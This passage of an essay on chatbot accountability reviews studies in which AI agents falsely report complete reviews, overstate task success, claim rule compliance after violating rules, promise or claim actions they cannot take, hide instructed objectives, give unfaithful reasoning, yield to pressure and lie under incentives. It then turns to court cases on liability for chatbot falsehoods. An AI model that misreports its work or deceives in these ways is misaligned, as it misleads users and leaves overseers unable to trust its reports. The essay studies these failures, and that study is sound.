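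It is harder to identify who is accountable for a statement when it comes from an agent, a chatbot that carries out long tasks with software tools. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 61 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 handed part of the work to subagents, which are other agents that it started. The researchers also ran other companies' models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for agents. A sentence in an agent's report may therefore depend on a subagent that has since shut down and that ran one company's model inside another company's product. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The difficulty comes mainly from how agents are deployed, since an operator can deal with much of it by stating who runs the whole arrangement.

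### Whether the report matches the record

If the clerk denies having said 22:10 and nobody else heard him, the traveller will struggle to hold him to it. A chatbot's statements can be easier to establish, because its operator can keep a record of every word it produces. But a speaker who answers for a claim must also give an account of it that agrees with the record, and current systems often fail to do so.

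Smyth and colleagues could check this because an agent's transcript records every file it opens. They gave twelve models up to five reviewing tasks each, such as looking for security problems in a billing service, and ran each task 20 times. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model can take in at once, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In their final reports, they admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, left it out in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409, so about 80% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader.

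Models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completeness in 59% of its incomplete reviews and was never merely silent about a gap. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in about 10% of its incomplete reviews and was silent in 66%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

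Reports can be misleading even when the work is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies such reports and finds that 235 (69.3%) overstate how far the task succeeded. In one case, an agent ran a code checker and reported "All clean", but the surviving record showed only that the check had run. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) looks at agents that broke a rule during their work. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of its 20 violations, and Muse Glimmer 30B after 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, though they committed only 10 and 5 violations.

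A railway chatbot could fail in the same way by writing "I've checked tonight's departures" without having looked anything up. The deployment's log would contain no lookup. The agents in these tests could see their own actions, so the false account comes from the model, not the deployment. An operator can still reduce the harm by automatically printing the logged lookups or opened files next to the model's text.

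### Training models to admit what they did

Developers might also train models to admit their faults. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a correct answer in one exchange and a wrong answer in another. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 short exchanges, which contain nothing about secret aims.

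They then gave the model long tasks with an instruction to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. In one task it had to arrange travel for a group of visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. Afterwards the researchers asked it whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where *P* is the share of its admissions that were true and *R* is the share of real hidden objectives that it admitted. The original GPT-4.1 denied having one every time and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, and it almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

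That is a striking result from so little training, but the admissions had limits. The model reported what its instructions contained, whether or not it had carried them out. It also made more denials when the researchers asked open questions without a multiple-choice one first. And after fine-tuning, it pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. A clerk who always admitted to misdirecting passengers but kept doing it would be only partly accountable.

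A company also cannot assume that such honesty will survive further training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already tended to admit failure and trained it to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 training runs with different random seeds, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the software grouped the examples for processing, which should make no difference apart from rounding error, moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%.

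The cause seems to be that the reward didn't specify whether the model should admit mistakes. Feng and colleagues tested this with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." When no feature of the prompt determined its use, its frequency after training varied from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. They could also make admissions more consistent by discouraging the model from drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it had failed, though this reduced accuracy somewhat in the smaller models. The experiments show that two versions of a model with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in whether they admit mistakes, which a buyer comparing only accuracy would not notice. They used small models and puzzles, so they don't show how unstable a commercial chatbot is.

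### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If the traveller asks the clerk why he said 22:10, she wants the reason he actually had, because a plausible one made up on the spot won't help her find the fault. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning reveals the model's actual grounds by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

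Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how often models acknowledge in their reasoning a hint that changed their answer. He gave twelve open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information that the model ought not to use. He counted only cases where the hint changed the answer, so if a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 8 of those, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. Over 41,832 runs, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Earlier tests had found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

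Suppose the traveller types "I think it's 22:10, is that right?" and the model answers yes because she suggested that time, but the reason it gives is that suburban lines usually run until after ten. She would take this as independent support for her guess, when the model has only repeated it.

The large differences between models suggest that the lack comes from training and that developers can reduce it, but part of it comes from deployment. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the text a model generates while "thinking", which many products hide or shorten, with the answer the user sees. Keyword counts showed that 87.5% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. A keyword doesn't show that the model treated the hint as its reason, so 87.5% may be too high. Still, a company that shows only the answer withholds some of the evidence about where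 the answer came from.

To find out what a chatbot's answer about trains was based on, the railway can do better than rely on the model's explanation. It can log which timetable file the chatbot retrieved, change the time in a copy of the file, and see whether the answer changes too. If it does, the answer was based on the file. But when a model answers from training alone, there is no file to change, and nobody can yet routinely trace the answer back to the pages that produced it.

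People also misreport their reasons, often sincerely, so the clerk doesn't fully meet this condition either, but he can usually show her the page he read.

### Yielding to evidence but not to pressure

A speaker who never changes his mind can't be corrected, and one who changes it whenever anybody objects isn't really being corrected. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) expresses this as two requirements. Let *Q* be a question, *C* the evidence in the conversation, *C′* some different evidence, and *P_j* a claim to authority of strength *j*, with ∅ for no pressure. If π(· | …) stands for the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers, then it should satisfy

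π(· | P_j, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q)

π(· | P_j, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P_j, C′, Q)

Suppose the conversation includes a timetable, and a user who claims to be an expert insists that the last train leaves at 23:05. Under the first line, his insistence should not change the model's answer, while under the second, a different timetable should change it. A model that answered "22:10" regardless of the evidence would satisfy the first line and violate the second. The second line is weak as it stands, because a model that saw better evidence and changed to another wrong answer would satisfy it.

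*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) avoids this weakness in a test called CoPE-Bench by fixing the right answer to each question beforehand. In its most informative condition, the model has three answers to choose from. In the train example, these might be its original 22:10, the user's unsupported 23:05 and the 21:50 in a document supplied with the question. The model's choice shows whether it was stubborn, gave way to the user or updated on the document. But the documents are deliberately false, so the test strictly measures whether a model follows the document it is given, and a model that recognised the document as false and kept its answer would count as stubborn.

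Relying on documents is good only if the reader can tell reliable ones from unreliable ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) finds that models respond to whether a source sounds methodologically careful and hardly at all to whether its statistics are possible. On the study's index, impossible figures scored within 0.03 of valid ones for every model, and letting the models reason at length didn't help. A chatbot might therefore change its answer as readily for a forged timetable with the railway's logo as for a real one.

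A simpler test is to apply pressure with no content at all. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures how often three small, older models gave way to such pressure on general-knowledge questions. The rates were 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the models are similar in size, this wide spread suggests that the difference comes from training. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also cites work that found susceptibility to depend strongly on fine-tuning choices.

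*Not One Belief* (2026) adds that empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, but neither a challenge nor asking again corrected wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and abandons a tenth of its correct answers when a user types "Are you sure?" If it corrects none of its wrong answers, a user who challenges every answer lowers its score from 80 to 72. The clerk usually checks again when asked "Are you sure?" A chatbot needs something to check, such as a live timetable, which the railway can supply.

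These tests also treat a claim to authority as mere pressure, though it is sometimes good evidence. If the stationmaster tells a clerk that the last train now leaves at 21:50, the clerk has good reason to believe her. A chatbot can't see who is typing, so it can't tell whether the same sentence comes from someone who knows or someone who is bluffing. Letting staff log in would give the model a way to tell the difference.

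### Corrections that outlast the conversation

A correction in one conversation doesn't help the next passenger unless the system stores it. It also doesn't help passengers who asked earlier and are already on their way to the station. The test is to correct the chatbot, ask again in a new conversation, and check whether anyone has told the earlier passengers.

A plain chatbot meets neither half of this requirement. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe the basic chatbot as a system that runs only when the user sends a message, remembers no past conversations and can't contact anyone. Some products have a memory tool, but it may store a correction only for the user who made it, and the model may fail to use the tool. When Tang and colleagues gave four small models such a tool, 10.4% of the replies reported that something "has been saved" when the model had saved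 nothing.

A company can correct the answer for every later user by retraining the model, but as the puzzle experiments suggest, this can unintentionally change other behaviour. For a train time, correcting the file the chatbot reads would be quicker. To reach passengers who already have the wrong time, the railway could search its logs for the 22:10 and message those who left a contact address. None of this requires a better model, because the failure comes almost entirely from deployment. It is probably the easiest of the seven to fix where the stakes justify the cost.

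### Promises that a deployment cannot keep

A speaker controls what it says only if it can hold to what it takes to be true and do what it undertakes to do. Löhr notes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that control and the ability to foresee what will happen are the usual conditions for responsibility. He repeats Andreas Matthias's example of a lift that learns from traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can no longer predict or control what the lift does, and the lift can't be said to have decided anything.

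A chatbot's promises are a good test of its control, because anyone can check the facts that determine whether it can keep them. If the traveller asks it to tell her when the timetable changes and it replies "I'll let you know", the promise is empty unless something will run later and send her a message. Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*. In their account, a commitment specifies who owes what action to whom, what triggers it, when it is due and what would cancel it. It is empty if nothing in the chatbot's tools or the way it is run can carry out the action. The promise is already defective when the user reads it, so there is no need to wait to see whether the chatbot breaks it.

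One study tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests, such as remembering an allergy or saying when a job has finished. Across five setups, the models had no tools, basic tools, or basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory, or a way to pass requests to staff. With no tools and no description of the setup, 45.9% of the replies failed. Most failures were empty promises, and in 8.7% of all replies the model claimed to have already done something it had not, such as setting a reminder. An automatic checker labeled the replies and was sometimes too strict, but the failure rate would still be at least 31.5% after correcting for its false alarms.

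GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions and mostly explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted, though it was also the judge of its own replies. Empty promises are therefore not an unavoidable result of how language models work. But many companies use small models because they are cheap, and a railway might well do the same.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the small models: telling them the facts about their setup, instructing them when to use a tool and when to decline, and having the checker flag bad replies for them to rewrite. The changes are in percentage points.

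| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Requests wrongly refused, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

In the first column, a few sentences describing the setup cut the failures nearly in half, so much of the problem comes from deployment. In the second column, where a scheduler was available, those sentences no longer helped. Even with no remedy applied, the models failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, and these failures lie with the model. Rewriting the reply removes such a promise, but the user still doesn't get the reminder.

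### Holding to an answer under instructions

Control also involves whether a system keeps to what it elsewhere treats as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a way that doesn't depend on how much a model knows. The researchers first give the model an incentive to state something false, for example by asking it to produce a misleading statistic for the public. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement made under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies.

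Among the ten models the researchers highlighted, the share of lies on 1,500 such cases ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate answers when asked neutrally (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest under pressure (−0.60).

Ren and colleagues define a lie as stating what one doesn't believe with the intention that someone accept it, but they build the intention into the scenarios rather than testing whether the model has it. In some scenarios, the model drafts text for a person to use on others. If a manager has it write a false press release, the company's statement is false and the manager is to blame, as with Nixon and his spokesman. The benchmark then shows that the model is a tool that will write falsehoods when told to, which is still worth knowing.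 Cases where the model misinforms the person it is talking to bear most directly on accountability.

These models are all old now, and later ones probably do better. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news item, lists MASK as one of several measures Anthropic uses. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Both rely on Anthropic's tests of its own models. But the reviewing agents described above were also recent models, and they misreported their work even though nobody pressed them to.

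People outside a model can directly change how honest it is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while it generated text raised its honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Anthropic has also studied models deliberately fine-tuned to follow a secret rule and deny doing so. Users would want to know who set a chatbot's level of honesty and why. The developer sets it in training and the operator can change it with instructions, so they already have much of the control that accountability requires.

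### Remorse, punishment and a face

The last condition is the most disputed. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if losing credibility would be bad for that speaker. Sparrow and Flenady require more, and they note that writers who agree that machines can't be responsible give different reasons. Deborah Johnson's reason is that machines lack mental states and intentions that arise from freedom. Carissa Véliz treats algorithms as tools, for which the people who make and use them are responsible.

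Sparrow's own explanation, developed over two decades, begins with our practice of holding people responsible. To hold someone responsible, we must be able to conceive of him feeling remorse and of punishment being appropriate. We must also be able to conceive of feeling remorse ourselves if we had blamed him unjustly. Sparrow and Flenady, following Wittgenstein, present these as claims about how the concepts work, so no experiment on a particular machine could overturn them.

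We rely on a clerk's face and tone of voice to tell whether he feels remorse or is merely annoyed at getting into trouble. Sparrow and Flenady hold that if nobody could draw this distinction even in principle, the word "remorse" would have no content. They ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse, and how we would know that we had succeeded in punishing it. In their view, no amount of further behaviour could establish that a machine was feeling something and not pretending to. If they are right, a traveller couldn't tell from a chatbot's "I'm sorry, the last train was at 21:50" whether it felt remorse, however well the apology was worded.

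One difficulty is that people also express remorse in letters, and a person with a paralysed face can feel it as deeply as anyone. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that we understand the letter because we already know what remorse looks like in human beings. That is plausible, but even if we need the body to learn the concept, it doesn't follow that everything we apply it to must have such a body. They would also have to explain why a robot with a mobile face could only pretend, when a person's face also shows us only behaviour. They describe the details as properly controversial.

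Other philosophers require less, basing responsibility on responsiveness to reasons. On these accounts, the best known of which is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, an agent must be able to recognise reasons for acting differently and act on at least some of them. We could add that the agent must respond to penalties, which still wouldn't require it to have feelings or a face. The test would be whether the prospect of a penalty for false statements makes the agent more careful about its next statement.

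Fine-tuning alone doesn't make a chatbot accountable for truth, because a poor score is no more a penalty for the chatbot than recalibration is for a thermometer. The chatbot recognises some reasons to change its answer, such as a timetable that contradicts it, but the tests of pressure and evidence show that it responds to these reasons unevenly. It doesn't respond at all to penalties in the relevant sense.

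### Companies, which have no feelings either

Companies are a useful test for both views, because people hold them responsible every day. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century lord chancellor, supposedly complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". A railway company can't feel shame, yet a traveller who complains to it isn't making the mistake she would make by complaining to the departure board.

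This is awkward for Sparrow's account. He could say that companies are responsible only in law, or that calling them responsible is a way of talking about the people in them. Or he could say that a company does have faces, those of its directors and staff, who can feel remorse for what it did and express it on its behalf. The second answer is better, but it doesn't support holding the chatbot responsible. Any remorse for the 22:10 would be felt by people at the railway, and Sparrow and Flenady think those people must ultimately be responsible.

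The less demanding view easily accommodates companies. A railway that loses passengers or pays compensation because of wrong departure times has a reason to check them. Its managers can understand that reason, see the loss in their budgets and change the railway's procedures. The railway also does well on the other six conditions. It has a registered name, keeps files, can trace where a wrong time came from, can reject a groundless complaint and accept a good one, can post notices, and can decide what its staff and machines tell the public. It may do all this badly, but it has the means to respond to a complaint at every stage.

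One could object that a company has something to lose only indirectly, because fines matter to it only because they hurt people, such as shareholders who lose money or managers who lose their jobs. That may be true, and it explains why giving a chatbot money would change nothing. Suppose the railway set aside a fund in the chatbot's name, and the fund paid for the traveller's taxi. She would be compensated, but the chatbot would be no worse off, since it had no use for the money and represented no one's interests. The fund would work as insurance, and whoever had to refill it would be the party with something at stake.

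The comparison therefore counts against requiring a speaker to have feelings in order to be accountable. A chatbot still would not qualify. Like a company, it has no remorse, but it also lacks the more ordinary things that let us hold a company to its word. Löhr's proposal to extend responsibility to some chatbots would have to supply these things before it could help the traveller.

### If a system were conscious, or cared

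A conscious system might not care whether people believed what it said about trains. It would have interests, perhaps strong ones, but nothing at stake in whether its statement about the 22:10 train was true. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, a system might have something at stake without being conscious. If it cared about being a reliable source, it would have something to lose if its record got worse. Sparrow and Flenady would still ask how anyone could see its remorse.

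To be accountable for truth, a system would have to care about being right, or about a reputation it could keep only by being right. Caring about approval would not be enough, because it would give the system a motive to flatter, and the system might then mislead the traveller more readily than one with no motives.

Even then, six conditions would remain. A conscious chatbot that forgot each conversation couldn't answer for what it had said in the last one, and its regret wouldn't carry over to its conversations with other passengers. It would also become more urgent to settle which entity is accountable. The same weights may run in thousands of conversations at once, and if each were a subject of experience, punishing the weights for a mistake in one conversation would punish the other subjects for something they hadn't done. Sparrow's third requirement would then apply, because we would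 have reason for remorse if we punished the wrong subject.

We also couldn't find out whether a model feels remorse just by asking it. Li and colleagues changed what a model reported about itself by training it on 770 short examples on school subjects. Someone could presumably train a model to profess or deny remorse with as little effort. A model's statements about remorse are therefore weak evidence until researchers can check them against something else.

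### How current systems measure up

The marks below are for current chatbots and agents, considered apart from the companies that run them.

| Condition | Mark | Evidence | Where the lack comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable bearer | Met, if the product is the bearer | A named product outlasts the conversation; weights, persona and conversation each fall short | Deployment |
| Record | Partly met | Transcripts exist, but about 80% of incomplete file reviews came with a misleading report | Logs from deployment, false reports from the model |
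| Access to grounds | Partly met | Reasoning acknowledged the hint that changed an answer in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model | Mostly the model; some products also hide the reasoning |
| Correction by evidence, not pressure | Partly met | Three small models gave way to empty pressure at rates from 0.8% to 38.6%; models hardly noticed impossible statistics | Mostly the model |
| Corrections that reach others | Unmet | A plain chatbot keeps no memory and can contact nobody | Deployment |
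| Control | Partly met | Empty promises and false claims of action in 45.9% of small models' replies and 4.4% of a strong model's; older models contradicted their own neutral answers under pressure in 27% to 63% of cases | Both |
| Something to lose | Unmet | No sign of interests that a penalty could affect; companies show that feelings may not be necessary | The model |

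## Whom the law holds responsible for false statements

A chatbot owns nothing, so anyone it has harmed needs a person or company to claim against. A tribunal in Canada and courts in the United States and Germany have considered whether the company that runs the chatbot can be held liable. In the Canadian case, the claimant had relied on a false statement. In the other two, the false statement was about the claimant, and the danger was that other people would believe it.

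### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. According to its chatbot, he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket. He paid the full price and applied a few days later. Air Canada refused, because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

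In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, and that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

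Moffatt won his claim of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customers reasonable care and had not taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on the answer. As for the link, the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was right and another wrong. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

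The tribunal deals with small claims, and other courts need not follow its decisions. Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and it would also apply to the traveller whom the railway's chatbot sent to an empty platform. The reasoning also fits the version of proxy assertion in which a company's public invitation determines what a chatbot may state on its behalf, rather than the company's private files.

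### A reader who did not believe the answer

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about firearms, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights organisation had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but later produced a summary saying the organisation had accused Mark Walters, a radio presenter, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

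In May 2025, a trial court in Georgia decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in the company's favour without a full trial. It gave three grounds, any of which would have been enough:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and in this conversation ChatGPT had also produced warnings that it couldn't open the link and that its information ended before the lawsuit began.
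- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and the court refused to treat the release of an imperfect system as negligent in itself. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- He could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

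The actual malice requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence before Riehl did, so nobody there could have known that it was false. A public figure would have a better chance if he had told the company about the falsehood and the company had let the chatbot repeat it. *Walters* is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. A private person would have a stronger case if he had lost customers because readers believed a chatbot's false statement about him.

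### Why Google's summary was Google's own statement

AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model that Google shows above its ordinary search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, brought up an overview that began with "Yes". It linked the publisher and a related company to firms that had nothing to do with them, described how the supposed scam worked and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't concern either company.

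The publishers asked the Munich Regional Court for an injunction. Google replied that it merely displayed other people's information. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes between direct and indirect "interferers". A direct interferer answers for its own content. A search engine that only lists links is an indirect interferer and is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, citing decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about search results and autocomplete.

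On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I held that Google was a direct interferer (LG München I, 2026). The overview was written in its own words and under its own headings, and its opening "Yes" answered the question instead of listing pages that might answer it. Above all, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the system, offered it to the public, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

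The Federal Court had protected search engines because nobody could use the internet without them and because they can't investigate who wrote every page they list. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Google's overviews. People can navigate the internet with links alone, and Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The autocomplete case concerned suggested search terms, while an overview gives an answer.

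The court also considered what would happen if it accepted Google's defence. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because they hadn't made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a falsehood that took some checking to expose. Löhr worried that conversations with chatbots create duties that nobody bears. The Munich court faced a similar gap and assigned the duty to the company that offered the system.

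Google had received ample notice. On 2 February 2026, the publishers' lawyers sent a formal demand by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, but they rejected the idea that it only has to react to obvious violations.

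The injunction forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google's system was producing different text by the time of the judgment, but the court held that the original claims could return, and Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent this. The court's reasoning is sensible for a system whose output can change from one request to the next.

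The publishers lost on two points. The court didn't consider an alleged link to a debt-collection agency damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to disprove it, and they hadn't. Another statement they complained about appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

### The appeal and the other German courts

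Google announced an appeal and argued that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. No higher court ruled on the appeal. The Decoder later reported that the parties had settled out of court, and Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* adds that neither side would say whether any money was paid.

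A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes how Google's AI Mode had attached a serious criminal allegation to a doctor who had recently left a hospital. The legal proceedings in its answer were real but concerned another man. Google had refused to act on the doctor's complaint. The court issued its order without first hearing Google, which can still challenge it. The case shows that checking each fact separately isn't enough, because a system can combine true facts into a false statement about the wrong person.

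In June 2026, a Berlin court had taken the opposite view and treated AI Overviews as a new kind of search result. But that case was a trademark dispute over links to imitation perfumes, and the summary accurately repeated what other sites said. The two approaches might be compatible if a company is directly liable for what its system adds and only indirectly liable for what it repeats. A Hamburg court took a middle position. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), it attributed an overview to Google but held that Google was not liable for every error and had to respond only once the person concerned had shown that a claim was false. The Federal Court of Justice may soon have to consider the wider question. Vetrugno notes that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related unfair-competition case.

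### What a warning can do

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, but a similar argument failed for Google in Munich. Google told the court that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges replied that a speaker doesn't escape liability just because further research could disprove the statement. German press law already protects people from what a "front-page reader" will believe after reading a newspaper's headline and not the article inside. An overview is as complete in itself as a headline, and this one contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful than Google claimed if people had to check every link.

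The judges viewed warnings differently, but the cases also differed in their facts and in the law that applied. Riehl was the only reader and had read specific warnings that bore directly on his question, while anyone who typed the suggested search could see the Munich overview. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, whereas a German court can order a direct interferer to stop even if it was not at fault. So neither case shows that a warning always prevents liability or that it never does.

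Warnings have long affected whether people who relied on a false statement can recover their losses. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a favourable report on one of the agency's clients. Britain's highest court accepted that a careless statement could make its author liable for such a loss, but the agency still lost because the bank had given its report "without responsibility". English law now lets courts disregard some unfair disclaimers, particularly those addressed to consumers.

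A company's advertising may also encourage the reliance that its disclaimers warn against. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares the advertising for several chatbots with their disclaimers. Microsoft promoted its Bing chatbot as a way to "Get an actual answer", but elsewhere told users to check the facts before making decisions. A general notice like this accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. A notice that the chatbot has no access to tonight's departures would give the traveller a reason to check the board. If a court distinguished between these two kinds of warning, companies would also have a reason to write the more useful, specific kind.

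### Which interest each law protects

Defamation law protects reputation, so it doesn't help the traveller who was given a false departure time. If the chatbot had also falsely said that a named clerk deliberately misleads passengers, the clerk might have a claim.

The law on negligent misstatement, under which Moffatt won, protects people who lose money by reasonably relying on careless information. Much depends on what care one could expect. An American judge, Learned Hand, suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that 10,000 people a month ask the railway's chatbot about the last train, that 2% get a wrong time, and that half of those take a taxi costing €40. The expected loss is

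10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × €40 = €4,000 a month

If a live timetable would prevent nearly all of these errors for €500 a month, the railway is careless not to connect one. (The figures are invented.) The company behind a general chatbot can't make the same calculation for every subject its users might raise. It would probably also deny that it owed her any duty of care in what its chatbot said about trains, so her claim against it would be much weaker.

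The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections, even if their reputation hasn't suffered. In 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block output about him but could not correct the date alone. This limitation follows from the way a model stores what it has learned, and it is a problem for a company required to correct errors. The Munich publishers could not rely on the regulation because it protects only human beings.

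Product liability law protects mainly life, health and property. It requires no carelessness, only a defective product that causes the harm.

| Legal route | Interest protected | A case about trains | Could the traveller recover her taxi fare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Reputation | The chatbot accuses a named clerk of misleading passengers on purpose | No |
| Negligent misstatement | Money lost through reasonable reliance | The railway's chatbot gives 22:10 for a train that leaves at 21:50 | Yes, if the railway was careless and she reasonably relied on the answer |
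| Data accuracy | Correct information about a living person | The chatbot gives the wrong employer for the clerk | No, because a timetable isn't personal data |
| Product liability | Mainly life, health and property | The chatbot tells a walker that no more trains are due, and one hits him on the crossing | No, because her loss is only financial |

In copyright law, too, a Munich court held the operators of a language model liable for its infringing outputs, at least when a user's prompts were simple (LG München I, 2025).

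### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. An older chatbot may come under the new rules if a later update changes it substantially. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, and this could include the developer of a model used in another company's product.

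A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when only the company can inspect the system. Courts can therefore order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, courts can presume the product was defective. A company can't exclude its liability by contract, and according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

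| The directive covers | The directive leaves out |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss, such as the taxi fare |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to reputation, privacy violations and discrimination as such |
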